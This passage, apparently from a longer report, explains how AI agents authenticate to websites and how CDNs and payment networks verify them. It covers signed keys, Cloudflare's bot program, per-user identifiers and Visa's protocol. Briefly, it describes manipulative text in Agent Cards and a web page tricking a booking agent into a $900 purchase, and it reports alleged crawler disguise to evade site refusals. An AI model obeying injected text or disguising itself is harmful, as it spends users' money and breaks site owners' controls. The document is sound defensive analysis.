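Agents also send each other messages that aren't requests for web pages. Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) so that agents from different companies could hand each other tasks. For example, Tripfinder's agent might ask a hotel chain's agent to find a room. It would first read the hotel agent's Agent Card, a file that describes what that agent can do and where to send tasks.

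A2A lets the publisher sign this card. The signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it, even if the reader got it from a directory rather than the hotel. It doesn't cover the messages the agents exchange afterwards, which need their own protection. The reader must also know whose key it is, because a forger could sign a false card and link it to their own key.

A valid signature doesn't make the description true either. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) sorts abuses of Agent Cards into ten attacks, including false claims about an agent's abilities and text that manipulates other agents into choosing it. It proposes having a language model read each card before use. In a controlled test, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. Attackers who know about the check could adapt their wording.

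Few agents publish a card. *We Have All the Cards* probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards, about one per 116,000 domains.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who vouches for the key | What it names | How a key is withdrawn | Does it survive a CDN in the middle? | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Nobody but the operator, who publishes it | A web address | The operator removes it, and verifiers' copies expire | Yes, if the CDN forwards the signed parts unchanged | IETF working-group draft, already in use by CDNs and agent platforms |
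| Agent Name Service | A registration authority | A host name and a software version | The authority revokes the certificate and logs this | The identity certificate doesn't, but anyone can still read the log and DNS records | Drafts; GoDaddy runs a registry |
| Mutual TLS | A certificate authority | Whatever the certificate names | The authority revokes the certificate, or it expires | No, the site depends on the CDN's report | Common between business partners; a proposal for agents on the open web |
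| Signature-Key | Nobody, the operator, a certificate authority or a token's issuer | A key, a web address or the name in a certificate or token | Depends on how the sender supplies the key | Yes, on the same condition as Web Bot Auth | Draft, put forward for adoption in February 2026 |
| WIMSE tokens | An issuer that both sides trust | One running piece of software | The token expires | Yes, if the path and other signed parts stay the same | IETF working-group draft with one listed proof of concept |
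| A2A signed cards | Whoever signs the card, usually the operator | An agent and its abilities | The signer stops publishing the key | Yes, because the signature is part of the file | Optional in A2A, where few agents have public cards |

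## How do content-delivery networks decide which agents to verify?

A site that leaves signature checks to its CDN also lets the CDN decide which signatures to accept. Cloudflare has published the most detail about how it makes that decision. Operators apply to its verified-bot program, and Cloudflare checks their applications. It labels requests from the agents it accepts so that site owners can write rules for those requests.

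Under the procedure in Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025), a valid signature earns the label only if Cloudflare already knows the signing key, so the operator has to register first. Meunier and Major's draft, by contrast, lets a verifier fetch the key directory of an operator it has never come across. If Tripfinder doesn't register, Cloudflare applies its ordinary bot filters, as if the requests had no signature.

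### Applying to Cloudflare

To register its flight-booking agent, Tripfinder would go through these steps, which combine Cloudflare's technical instructions with the application form that Laxman described in August 2026:

1. It generates an Ed25519 key pair, the only type of key that the instructions cover.
2. It publishes a signed key directory at the reserved path. Cloudflare requires the signatures, which the IETF draft only recommends.
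3. It opens a Cloudflare account, which can be a free one, and submits the address of the directory.
4. On the same form, it declares what the agent does, how it uses what it reads, and whether Tripfinder or its customers decide where the agent goes.
5. It waits for the review. A page in the account shows whether the application is waiting, accepted or rejected.

The signature in the instructions' sample directory expires ten seconds after it is created, but the Cache-Control header lets caches keep the response for a day. If Tripfinder copies these settings and its website sits behind a cache that follows the header, the cache could send Cloudflare a copy whose signature expired hours ago, and the check would fail. The instructions also don't specify how often Cloudflare fetches a directory again after registration, so Tripfinder can't tell how early it has to publish a new key.

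Tripfinder also has to use the older format of the Signature-Agent header. The current IETF draft, co-written by a Cloudflare engineer, requires a label before the operator's address, but according to Cloudflare's instructions, verification fails if the header includes one. The draft's example, which uses the label `agent2`, would therefore fail at Cloudflare. Other verifiers may accept the older format, so it is probably the safer choice for now.

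Until August 2026, a Cloudflare employee checked every application against an internal set of criteria. This had become too slow because there were about seven times as many new bots a year as in 2023. Software now checks whether the bot is already in the catalogue, whether its User-Agent name is distinct from those of other bots, and whether its method of identification works. Cloudflare can immediately list a bot that passes, and its staff review the rest. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare hasn't published a target or typical time for reviews.

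These checks can confirm that Tripfinder's key works, but not that its agent does what the form says. Cloudflare can change a bot's category later if the bot doesn't behave as described.

### What Cloudflare requires

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for verifying a bot. The operator must identify the bot honestly, and the bot must not abuse the access it gets.

To identify an agent, Cloudflare accepts a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent name, or reverse DNS. Signing is therefore optional, so a site owner can't assume that a request labeled Verified was signed.

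To meet the condition on behaviour, a bot must obey robots.txt and send requests at a reasonable rate. Cloudflare must also not have caught it attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences. A new applicant has little record to judge, so this condition matters mostly after Cloudflare has accepted the bot.

Cloudflare also considers what a bot does with the content it collects. In *Your site, your rules*, the company's July 2026 announcement, Lee and Becker sort bots by whether they store nothing, keep excerpts and link back, or reproduce pages in full. Bots in the last group can't be Verified. An agent that quotes a fare and links to the airline could qualify, but one that republishes whole travel articles couldn't, even if it signed its requests honestly.

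Cloudflare may also require a minimum amount of traffic. Rijo reported in October 2026 that its policy requires more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. The current *Verified bots* page has no such minimum, so it is unclear whether Cloudflare still applies it. A crawler that sends one request a second, the limit Rijo quotes from the same policy, passes 1,000 in under 17 minutes, while an agent with 40 users who each cause 20 requests a day sends only 800.

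### How an operator can lose the label

Cloudflare gives six examples of breaches that lead to removal. Three are failing to patch a security flaw, using the bot for something other than its stated purpose, and, for AI crawlers, ignoring a site's request in robots.txt to slow down. The other three concern IP addresses, such as adding addresses that other services also use. None involves a stolen signing key, which would be the nearest equivalent for an operator that signs its requests.

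Cloudflare may remove the verified label from all of an organisation's bots if the organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or if it follows them with one bot and breaks them with another. This stops a company from running one compliant crawler for show while another ignores robots.txt. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* didn't include this clause.

Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". It could plausibly deter a large search engine. An operator with little traffic and a cheap domain has less to lose, though it would have to reapply under a new name.

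A bot removed from the program may still be listed in BotBase, Cloudflare's catalogue. Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that the catalogue can also track badly behaved bots, which Cloudflare marks as unverified. Site owners should therefore check a bot's status as well as whether it has an entry.

Accusations of bad behaviour are harder to settle than a failed signature check. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of changing its User-Agent names and rotating its IP addresses to get around sites' refusals, as PPC Land recounts. Disguised requests don't carry the operator's signature, so a CDN has to infer from other evidence who sent them. A falsely accused operator can't clear itself with its signed requests, because those don't show that it sent no unsigned ones. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page doesn't describe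 a notice period or an appeal.

Applicants have complained mainly about delay and silence. Operators told Cloudflare that submitting a bot felt like a "black box" and that they had to email support to learn whether anyone had looked at their application. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* said that operators who applied without an account could wait several weeks. Laxman announced in August 2026 that rejected applicants would now see the reason. Cloudflare's documentation still said to ask support for a time afterwards, so either the feature arrived late or the documentation was out of date.

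An honest bot can cause trouble for its users if it isn't verified. Uptime.com checks whether its customers' websites are working, and a site's bot filter can block those checks. According to *Cloudflare Verified Bot status*, a feature request to Uptime.com, each customer has to build their own exception for its bot, which is easy to get wrong. The request includes directions for applying for verified status, so Uptime.com had probably not applied yet, and this isn't evidence of a wrongful refusal.

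### Why Cloudflare changed its classes

On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began accepting signatures as a new way to join its existing verification program. Applicants had previously needed IP ranges or reverse DNS names, which involved manual checks, and Cloudflare promised faster approval to those who signed. The program suited crawlers and similar services, where the company that runs the bot also decides what it does.

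Remote browsers didn't fit this model. Cloudflare rents them out through a service then called Browser Rendering, and its customers decide which pages to visit. The company's URL Scanner uses the same browsers, but Cloudflare directs it and gives it a separate signature. URL Scanner could therefore be a verified bot, but Browser Rendering couldn't.

On 28 August 2025, Cloudflare created a second class, called signed agents, for services like Browser Rendering. To qualify, an agent had to take its instructions from end users, run on a platform that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with a separate policy. The first to join from other companies were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

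The names "signed" and "verified" were confusing because verified bots could sign their requests too. The two classes differed in who gave the instructions, which a site owner couldn't tell from the names. Having two classes also didn't help an owner who wanted to admit search crawlers but refuse those that collect training data, since both could be verified bots.

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into its Verified class, according to that day's version of its *Verified bots*. A separate field records who can operate each bot. "Direct" means a single operator controls it, and "Intermediary" means many end users can. Another field records the bot's behaviour, using eleven categories such as Search, Agent, Training and Transact (making purchases for users). A bot can belong to several categories.

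On the same day, Cloudflare changed its default settings, which had previously let all Verified bots through. The defaults still block unverified bots, but they now admit a Verified bot only if the site allows its category. An AI company can therefore be completely honest about its crawler and still have it blocked. Lee and Becker made this change after a year in which publishers had asked for finer choices than admitting or blocking everything.

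### What the label does for a site owner

All Cloudflare customers, including those on the free plan, can set separate policies for Search, Agent and Training bots. They can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads.

Lee and Becker announced that domains joining Cloudflare from 15 September 2026 would by default admit Search bots, but block Agent and Training bots on pages with ads. They take an ad as a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. If a travel magazine joined in October and kept those defaults, Tripfinder's agent couldn't read the magazine's hotel reviews for a user on pages with ads, even with a valid signature and the Verified label.

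Crawlers that serve two purposes caused more difficulty. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler both to build a search index and to collect training data. In July, Cloudflare planned to block these crawlers on any site that blocked training, which could have removed the site from search results. It dropped this plan on 15 September, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Site owners instead got a new option, Disallow AI Training, which adds a no-training rule to robots.txt and blocks crawlers that only collect training data, but still admits the three companies' crawlers for search.

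Cloudflare calls these three crawlers "Accountable", a label that its *Have it both ways* (2026) presents as part of a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The label depends heavily on trust because, as Rijo points out, the companies still receive the pages and could ignore the rule. Microsoft aims to support the rule only from early 2027. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training but under 1% block search, so many owners have reason to want such a compromise.

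A site owner needs finer controls to treat two booking agents differently. BotBase gives each bot a detection ID that owners can use in security rules, but only Enterprise Bot Management customers can use the dashboard version, according to Cloudflare's *BotBase*. Cheaper plans offer a yes-or-no field that shows whether a request comes from a verified bot. An owner could combine this field with the name in the User-Agent header, though another verified bot could send the same name.

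Signing can also make an agent easier to block. Cloudflare scores how likely a request is to come from a person, and in 2025 it always gave signed requests from its own Browser Rendering service a score of 1, the lowest. A site owner who blocks every low-scoring request will also block these agents unless the rule exempts them.

### One agent allowed, one limited and one charged

Suppose the airline pays for Enterprise Bot Management and allows the Agent category. Three signed, Verified agents visit regularly, and the airline writes a rule for each one's detection ID.

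| Agent | What the airline has noticed | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripfinder | It makes about two requests a second and often books tickets | Let it skip the bot checks | It can search and book without CAPTCHAs |
| Farebot | It makes five fare searches a second and seldom books | Allow 60 fare searches a minute | Of its 300 searches a minute, 240 get error 429 |
| Cabinscout | It copies 5,000 seat maps a day for a paid service | Charge one cent for each map | It pays $50 a day or goes without |

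The airline could charge Cabinscout through Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway, which works with a payment protocol called x402. When Cabinscout requests a seat map, it gets error 402 (payment required) and the price. It pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency usually tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with proof of payment. In July 2026, *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* reported that the gateway had only a waitlist. Cloudflare has since let sellers based in the United States apply for a closed beta, so the airline might not get in.

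Farebot and Cabinscout could try to avoid their rules by not signing their requests. They would then count as unverified bots, which Cloudflare blocks by default if it detects them. The limit and the charge therefore depend on how well Cloudflare recognises unsigned agents. If it often misses them, signing puts honest operators at a disadvantage.

The airline may soon be able to queue Farebot's extra searches instead of refusing them. Lee and Elmore say that Cloudflare plans to offer queues for legitimate bots towards the end of 2026.

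### Identity and payment

Cloudflare's plans for charging AI companies have depended to different degrees on identifying their crawlers. Pay Per Crawl, which began as a private beta in July 2025, charged for each page a crawler fetched, so the site had to identify the crawler. A year later, The Next Web (2026) reported that Cloudflare was replacing it with Pay Per Use, which pays publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer. The first partners were the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com.

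Under Pay Per Use, AI companies report how they use publishers' content, and Cloudflare handles the billing. A signature can show that You.com's crawler fetched an article, but not how many answers later used it, so the publisher depends on You.com's own count.

On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for content and services. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes the accompanying identity as optional. This makes sense because a seller who has received a cent for a seat map may not need to know who paid. Identity is useful when the seller wants to charge buyers different prices, refuse some of them, or trace one who misuses what it bought.

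### Other companies' programs

Several of Cloudflare's competitors also verify signed agents. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Vercel and Akamai among them. Vercel recognises the same three kinds of evidence as Cloudflare.

AWS's firewall admits verified AI agents by default, while Cloudflare now leaves the decision to the site's policy for each category. AWS's firewall could therefore admit a signed request from Tripfinder that Cloudflare would block at a similar site, even if neither site's owner had changed a setting.

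Fingerprint lets operators that register a signing agent choose the agent's name, category and provider, and it won't flag registered agents as malicious. Cloudflare also asks operators to classify their bots, but it can overrule them.

One company's approval doesn't seem to carry over to the others. AWS registered AgentCore's keys with several companies, but a developer that publishes its own keys may have to apply to each one itself and update each entry if its key directory moves. Shared lists of agents wouldn't necessarily change this, because each company would still decide which lists to trust.

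These companies also sell the filtering that makes their approval valuable. Cloudflare lets operators apply for verification for free and charges site owners for the most detailed controls. It also decides how to treat unverified bots by default, what bots must do to be verified, and whether its own bots qualify. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the result a moat around Cloudflare's business, though it accepts that vetting makes the label more trustworthy for the customers who rely on it.

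## How can a site deal with one customer of a shared agent?

Suppose 10,000 people use Tripfinder's agent to look for flights on the airline's website, and one of them, Victor, keeps having it reserve seats he never pays for. Tripfinder signs every request with the same key, so the signatures make all 10,000 people look like one visitor. If the airline blocks tripfinder.example, it stops Victor but also turns away the other 9,999 people.

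A limit on the operator isn't much better. If Tripfinder may hold 100 unpaid seats at a time, Victor can take all 100, and no other Tripfinder user can reserve one. A limit of two seats per user would solve this, but the airline can't apply it unless it can tell Tripfinder's users apart.

The airline could also send Tripfinder the times of the false reservations and ask it to deal with the customer responsible. Tripfinder could probably find Victor in its records. But the seats stay off sale until somebody answers the complaint, and Tripfinder may have no contract that obliges it to help.

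*reCAPTCHA and agents*, a set of slides from an IETF meeting, calls agents "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems put so much effort into detecting automation. It also argues that everyone's incentives are aligned, since sites want customers, including those who use agents. That holds for the other 9,999 customers, but Victor's incentives are not aligned with the site's.

### Cloudflare's principle

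Cloudflare took up this problem on 5 November 2026 in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, a position paper by Bryan Becker. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Becker is concerned with agents that take instructions from a person and control a browser or computer in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. He lists 14 problems that these agents create, including disputed purchases and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the ads. He argues that nearly all of these problems fall on sites.

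Becker's central rule, the Intermediation Principle, is that users and sites should keep the same business relationship, and everyone should keep the same security responsibilities, "regardless of intermediation". If the airline would ban Victor for making false reservations himself, it should be able to ban him for making them through an agent. It should also be able to give a loyal customer's agent the benefits the customer would get in person. The operator has duties of its own because an agent can work around the clock and do many things at once, which no user could.

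The principle is harder to apply to privacy. A person who checks fares without logging in doesn't give the airline a name, so an agent shouldn't have to either. But the person's own browser would reveal an IP address, a rough location and perhaps a cookie from an earlier visit, which a remote browser hides. The principle could therefore support both the airline's request for that information and the user's wish to stay as anonymous as before.

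Becker also argues that sites can't keep refusing intermediaries. Sites could once block visitors who used a VPN (a service that relays a person's traffic) and ask them to switch it off, but that stops working once most visitors come through agents. Rijo notes that the post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date by which most visitors will come through agents. But the case for controls on individual users doesn't depend on that forecast, because Victor is a problem even if Tripfinder has only 50 customers.

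### How a Hashed User ID works

Cloudflare's customers could already act against a single user in the week of the post, using what the company calls a Hashed User ID. This is probably the "User ID" described in Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the documentation for a product that detects fake sign-ups and stolen accounts. Tripfinder plays no part in making the identifier. Cloudflare derives it from the login details that a user gives the site:

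1. The airline turns on User ID in its Cloudflare settings.
2. Tripfinder's agent logs in to Victor's frequent-flyer account. The request passes through Cloudflare, which automatically recognises common login pages.
3. Cloudflare converts his username into a string of characters that is unique to the airline's zone, which is Cloudflare's term for a domain it manages.
4. The airline finds this string among its most active users and writes a rule to block it, or to challenge Victor with an extra test.

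Tripfinder's other users can carry on as before. A rule based only on the identifier also still applies to Victor's account if he switches to another agent or his own browser. It should also work for an agent that runs on his own computer, which, as Loosemore warns, a site may not be able to tell from an ordinary logged-in customer.

The identifier tells the airline little new about Victor, since he registered his username there. He gets a different identifier at a hotel chain even if he uses the same email address, so the two companies can't match him by comparing identifiers. They could still compare the email addresses in their customer records. If both companies are Cloudflare customers, Cloudflare handles both logins, so users have to trust it not to link the two.

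Cloudflare's documentation refers to both "hashing" and "encrypting" the login details. Nobody can reverse a hash, but someone who knows the method can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for a match, unless the calculation also includes a secret. With encryption, whoever holds the key can recover the original username.

The airline can review the IP addresses, locations, devices and browsers linked to each identifier. These details reveal less about people who use a remote browser, because they describe the operator's machines. All 10,000 Tripfinder users may appear to use the same browser in the same data center.

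### Where an account identifier fails

A Hashed User ID doesn't help if Victor can reserve seats without logging in. The airline could require agents to log in before they reserve anything, but then honest users would have to open accounts and trust their agents with access to them.

Victor could also open new accounts. Cloudflare flags disposable email addresses and those with random-looking names, such as a8xk2m9p@example.com. Some privacy services give people random addresses like this, so a strict rule would also hinder customers who use those services to protect their privacy.

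If a thief uses Tripfinder's agent to log in as somebody else with a stolen password, the identifier belongs to the victim, and blocking it locks the victim out. The airline would do better to ask for further proof of identity. If the thief tries 5,000 stolen passwords on 5,000 accounts, the airline sees 5,000 identifiers with one login attempt each, so none of them stands out.

A site with user accounts can also suspend Victor's account itself, without a CDN. The Hashed User ID is mainly a convenience that lets Cloudflare stop his requests before they reach the server and show his activity in one place. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the feature is available only in early access to Enterprise Bot Management customers, so most small sites would have to rely on their own account controls.

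### An identifier from the operator

Tripfinder could handle some of these cases by sending an identifier for each user. It could hash together Victor's Tripfinder account number, the airline's host name and a secret that only Tripfinder knows, then put the result in a header. Meunier and Major allow agents to sign extra headers, so the operator's signature could cover this one. Victor would have the same identifier on every visit to the airline and a different one at every other site. OpenID Connect, the login system, already offers site-specific identifiers.

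The airline could then apply its two-seat limit to guests as well as account holders, and it would notice one Tripfinder user trying 5,000 passwords. But it would have to trust Tripfinder to assign the identifiers honestly. A careless operator might give Victor a new identifier every time he opened another Tripfinder account, and a dishonest one might change his identifier on purpose. If too many new identifiers were misused, the airline could restrict all of Tripfinder's new identifiers, or Tripfinder as a whole, which gives Tripfinder a reason to police its customers.

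Any such system needs operators to cooperate. Becker announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to develop open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for, and to take them to bodies such as the IETF. Rijo points out that the coalition's members are unnamed, so it isn't clear whether any large operator has joined.

Becker's post also treats identification as a matter of degree, with a four-level scale of user identity. How much the airline needs to know about a user depends on the task. It can answer a fare search without knowing anything about the user. It has to recognise a returning user to enforce the two-seat limit, but doesn't need a name. It needs the passenger's legal name to issue a ticket.

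### Visa's signatures for browsing and paying

Payment companies want to know more about the user because somebody has to pay if a purchase goes wrong. Agents also tend to set off fraud systems built for human shoppers, as Visa's *From bot to buyer* explains. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. It uses the same IETF standard for signed messages as Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare (2025) presented as the protocol's authentication layer.

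Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* gives merchants the same basic steps for checking a signature as Web Bot Auth does. The main difference is that Visa keeps a registry of approved agents. A merchant, or the CDN in front of it, looks up the key there, so it relies on Visa's judgement of the operator as well as on the operator's own domain.

An approved agent can send three kinds of information, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*:

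- Agent intent indicates that Visa trusts the agent and that it wants to look up product details or make a purchase.
- Consumer recognition data shows whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant.
- Payment information, which is optional, helps the merchant complete the checkout.

The signature's tag shows whether an agent is browsing or paying. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* describes two values. With `agent-browser-auth`, an agent can compare prices or fill a shopping cart. With `agent-payer-auth`, it declares that the user has authorised it to charge a specific amount at this merchant, and the merchant should treat the request as a binding payment instruction.

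Suppose a user called Nadia wants a $412 ticket. Tripfinder's agent signs its fare searches with the browsing tag, and the airline may allow many of these because each does little harm. When Nadia approves the purchase, the agent signs a new request with the paying tag and includes her payment details. The tag is part of the signed text, so someone who copied a browsing signature couldn't turn it into a payment instruction by changing the tag.

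Replay is more dangerous with the payment signature because a second use could mean a second charge. The 24-hour maximum that Meunier and Major recommend for Web Bot Auth would be much too long here. A merchant should accept each payment signature only once, within a few minutes of its creation, and check that it covers the amount.

The tags also create a compatibility problem. A Web Bot Auth verifier may ignore any signature without the `web-bot-auth` tag, including Visa's, so an agent may have to sign twice to be recognised by both kinds of verifier.

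### What Visa's protocol proves about the shopper

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* says that a signature lets a merchant verify that an agent is legitimate and "has the user's permission to act". Meunier and Major claim much less, leaving consent and delegation to a site's policy or to separately signed fields. Visa's protocol supplies such fields.

But an agent's signature on such a field shows only that the agent claimed to have permission. If a web page tricks Tripfinder's agent into buying a $900 ticket, the agent can still sign a payment instruction for $900. To judge whether Nadia agreed, the merchant has to rely on how carefully Visa approves agents and on any evidence in the payment data that she confirmed the purchase herself. Loosemore suggests that a service also send the person a receipt, so that they can challenge what an agent did in their name.

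Visa's protocol would help the airline more with Nadia than with Victor. He never reaches the payment step, and if he has no account with the airline, the airline can't use the consumer recognition data to find one. The table compares the three approaches, assuming Tripfinder's agent supports each of them.

| Case | Hashed User ID | Operator's own identifier for each user | Visa's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
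| Victor holds seats while logged in | Singles out his account | Singles him out | May link him to his account |
| Victor holds seats as a guest | Doesn't help | Singles him out | Probably doesn't help |
| A thief tries 5,000 stolen passwords | Shows 5,000 accounts | Shows one Tripfinder user | Doesn't help |
| Nadia disputes a $900 ticket | Shows which account bought it | Shows which Tripfinder user bought it | Provides a signed payment instruction |

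Knowing which user was involved may also matter in court. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that an AI agent doesn't "access" a computer under the federal hacking law, because only a person can. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.*, observes that the hard part is working out which person did. An operator's signature identifies the operator, even if the user gave the harmful instruction.

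### Mastercard and other payment companies

Mastercard has its own program for purchases by agents, called Agent Pay. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, reports that Mastercard and American Express are also working with Cloudflare on an authentication layer that uses Web Bot Auth. Merchants could therefore reuse much of their checking software for all three networks, but they would still need each network's rules for what counts as an approved agent and a valid payment.

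These networks may not converge soon. Cloudflare said merchants using Visa's protocol could accept any payment method from an agent, including cryptocurrency, but Visa said its first specifications applied to its own network. Visa also said it was working with Coinbase on compatibility with x402, the payment protocol Cloudflare uses to charge agents.

Nuvei, a payment processor, supports Visa's protocol, and Visa is working with bot-management companies so their filters recognise its approved agents. That support makes it easier for merchants to accept signed purchases, but it isn't evidence that many shoppers are making them.

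### The privacy of the people behind the agents

An agent's errands can expose a lot about its user. Flanagan gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She also mentions people who use agents because of a disability, or to look for affordable housing. No single company in the transaction needs all of this information.

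A Hashed User ID adds little privacy risk for a user who has already logged in, provided that Cloudflare keeps each site's identifiers separate. An operator's identifier makes a guest less anonymous, because the airline could link Nadia's searches over several months without knowing her name. If she then bought a ticket, the airline could attach her name to all of them. Tripfinder could limit this by changing its users' identifiers every month, but that would also give Victor a clean record every month.

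Consumer recognition data could take away more. At present, Nadia can compare fares without logging in. If her agent discloses her frequent-flyer account while browsing, the airline can link her searches to her travel history before she decides to buy, and might use that to set the price. She would be better off if the agent withheld the data until checkout, or until she wanted a member's fare.

The answer depends partly on whose interests the agent serves. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, holds in *TAG Note explained* (2026) that software acting for a user owes that user protection, honesty and loyalty. By that standard, Tripfinder could reasonably help the airline stop Victor's false reservations, but it shouldn't volunteer Nadia's account details just because the airline wants them.

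In their current draft, Meunier and Major warn against tying a signing key to one person but don't forbid it. They prefer keys that represent a company, a role or a piece of software. They also advise that agents avoid signing information that could connect a user's activity across contexts, especially sensitive data.

The Hashed User ID stays within these limits because it leaves Tripfinder's key and signature unchanged, as would an identifier that Tripfinder created separately for each site. Visa's protocol also uses the agent's key instead of one for each shopper, but the agent sends information about the shopper along with its signature. Whether that follows the second piece of advice depends on the information. An account number that only the airline uses is fairly safe, but an email address or card number would let merchants match their records.

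The IETF working group has ruled out authenticating an agent's end user, and its charter also excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions. Visa does some of both, with its consumer data and its tags for browsing and paying. The charter doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what the group itself may standardise. If the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition wants an IETF standard that identifies users, it will have to persuade the group to change its charter or take the work elsewhere. One possible venue is the effort behind a session on agent delegation and traceability that Flanagan attended at the IETF's San Francisco meeting.

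## How much agent traffic is signed, and what happens to the rest?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all sign some requests, but Google signs only a subset and Meta only a small number, so the overall share is probably low.

Meta hasn't announced that it signs requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, noticed the signatures in traffic and described them in a LinkedIn post on 30 October 2026. The signatures came from Meta-WebIndexer, a search crawler, and Muse, an assistant that browses and shops from Meta's servers on people's behalf.

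### Who signs

Each date in this table is one by which there was public evidence of signing, so the operator may have started earlier.

| Agent | Operator | Signing by | How much it signs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 4 August 2025 | Its outbound requests | Cloudflare's post accusing Perplexity; Rijo |
| Browserbase's remote browsers | Browserbase | 28 August 2025 | Unclear | Cloudflare's list of signed agents |
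| AgentCore Browser | Amazon Web Services | 30 October 2025 | Every request, if the developer turns signing on | AWS's own announcement |
| Google-Agent | Google | 4 May 2026 | A subset, as an experiment | Google's guidance, reported by Rijo |
| Muse | Meta | About 12 October 2026 | A relatively small number | Segura's post, reported by Rijo |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Meta | About 12 October 2026 | A relatively small number | Segura's post, reported by Rijo |

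Google publishes instructions for checking Google-Agent's signatures, but it advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and reverse DNS by default. Meta's crawler documentation mentions only IP addresses. Segura thinks the signed requests may at first have carried the User-Agent name Meta-ExternalTest, which doesn't appear in that documentation. A verifier could still check them, because each signed request includes the address of its keys, but a site owner who relied on Meta's documentation wouldn't have known to look for signatures.

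Establishing who doesn't sign is harder. Catalogues such as Fingerprint's mark which bots sign, but they can be out of date. Meta had been signing for more than two weeks before Segura's post. Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity publish IP lists for their bots and may rely on those alone, but their absence from the table doesn't prove that they never sign.

Evidence that one agent signs its requests also doesn't show that the operator's other agents do. Segura found "at least two" Meta agents that sign, but didn't name Meta-ExternalAgent, which collects pages for training AI models.

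A shortage of software probably isn't the main obstacle. Meunier and Major list signing tools for Chrome, PHP and several Python web scrapers. Most of these tools follow an older version of the draft, so a developer may have to update them before every verifier accepts their signatures.

### Who checks

Most of the companies on the checking side filter traffic for many sites at once.

| Company | What it does with signatures | As of |
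|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Validates them across its network, but treats an agent as verified only if the operator has registered | July 2025 |
| Akamai and HUMAN Security | Hold AgentCore's keys | October 2025 |
| AWS's web firewall | Admits verified AI agents by default | November 2025 |
| DataDome | Checks signatures from AgentCore and Meta | October 2026 |
| Vercel | Accepts a signature as one of three ways to verify a bot | September 2026 |
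| Shopify and Stytch | Support the protocol, according to Rijo | September 2026 |
| Fingerprint | Detects signatures, but had paused this for AgentCore | November 2026 |

These checks aren't equally strict. According to Rijo, Cloudflare doesn't look for reused nonces, so it suggests setting signatures to expire after about a minute, far below the IETF draft's recommended maximum.

A company that checks a signature also doesn't necessarily act on the result. Many site owners who use Cloudflare, for example, may never have written a rule that treats signed agents differently. Counting all the sites behind these companies would therefore greatly overstate how many use signatures to make decisions.

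### Why the number of signers isn't a share of traffic

Suppose nine of ten agent operators sign everything and send 1,000 requests a day each, while the tenth signs nothing and sends 991,000. Then 90% of operators have adopted signing, but only 0.9% of all requests are signed. Google also appears only once on a list of adopters, whether it signs 1% of Google-Agent's requests or 99%.

The published traffic figures don't fill this gap because they measure other things.

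| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't the signed share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Radar's 57.4% | Requests for HTML pages that come from bots | It includes bots that don't sign |
| HUMAN Security's 67.5% | Training crawlers' share of AI-related traffic | It sorts traffic by purpose |
| DataDome's report for the third quarter of 2026 | AI traffic from July to September | The quarter ended before Meta's signatures appeared |
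| A 4,700% rise in a year, quoted by Loosemore | Visits to US shops in July 2025 by way of a link from an AI service | Most of these visitors were people |
| Fingerprint's 16 of about 130 | Bots that its catalogue marks as signed | It gives no traffic for each bot |

Cloudflare's Verified label isn't a substitute either, because a bot can earn it with an IP list. Segura's post gives no count or percentage, and it covers only the traffic that DataDome sees.

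HUMAN Security's figure allows a rough guess at the signed share. None of the agents in the table of signers is a training crawler. If training crawlers make up two-thirds of AI traffic and don't sign, at most one-third of that traffic is signed. The true share is probably much lower, because Google and Meta sign only some of their requests.

A site can count the signed requests it receives exactly, but it can only estimate how many unsigned requests come from agents, so any figure for the signed share is also an estimate. Say the airline receives 100,000 requests in a day. It finds valid signatures on 2,000, recognises another 38,000 as unsigned bot requests, and assumes the remaining 60,000 come from people. Signed requests then make up 5% of the bot traffic it has recognised. If half of those 60,000 requests actually come from agents, the share falls to 2.9%.

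### How the standard fell behind its schedule

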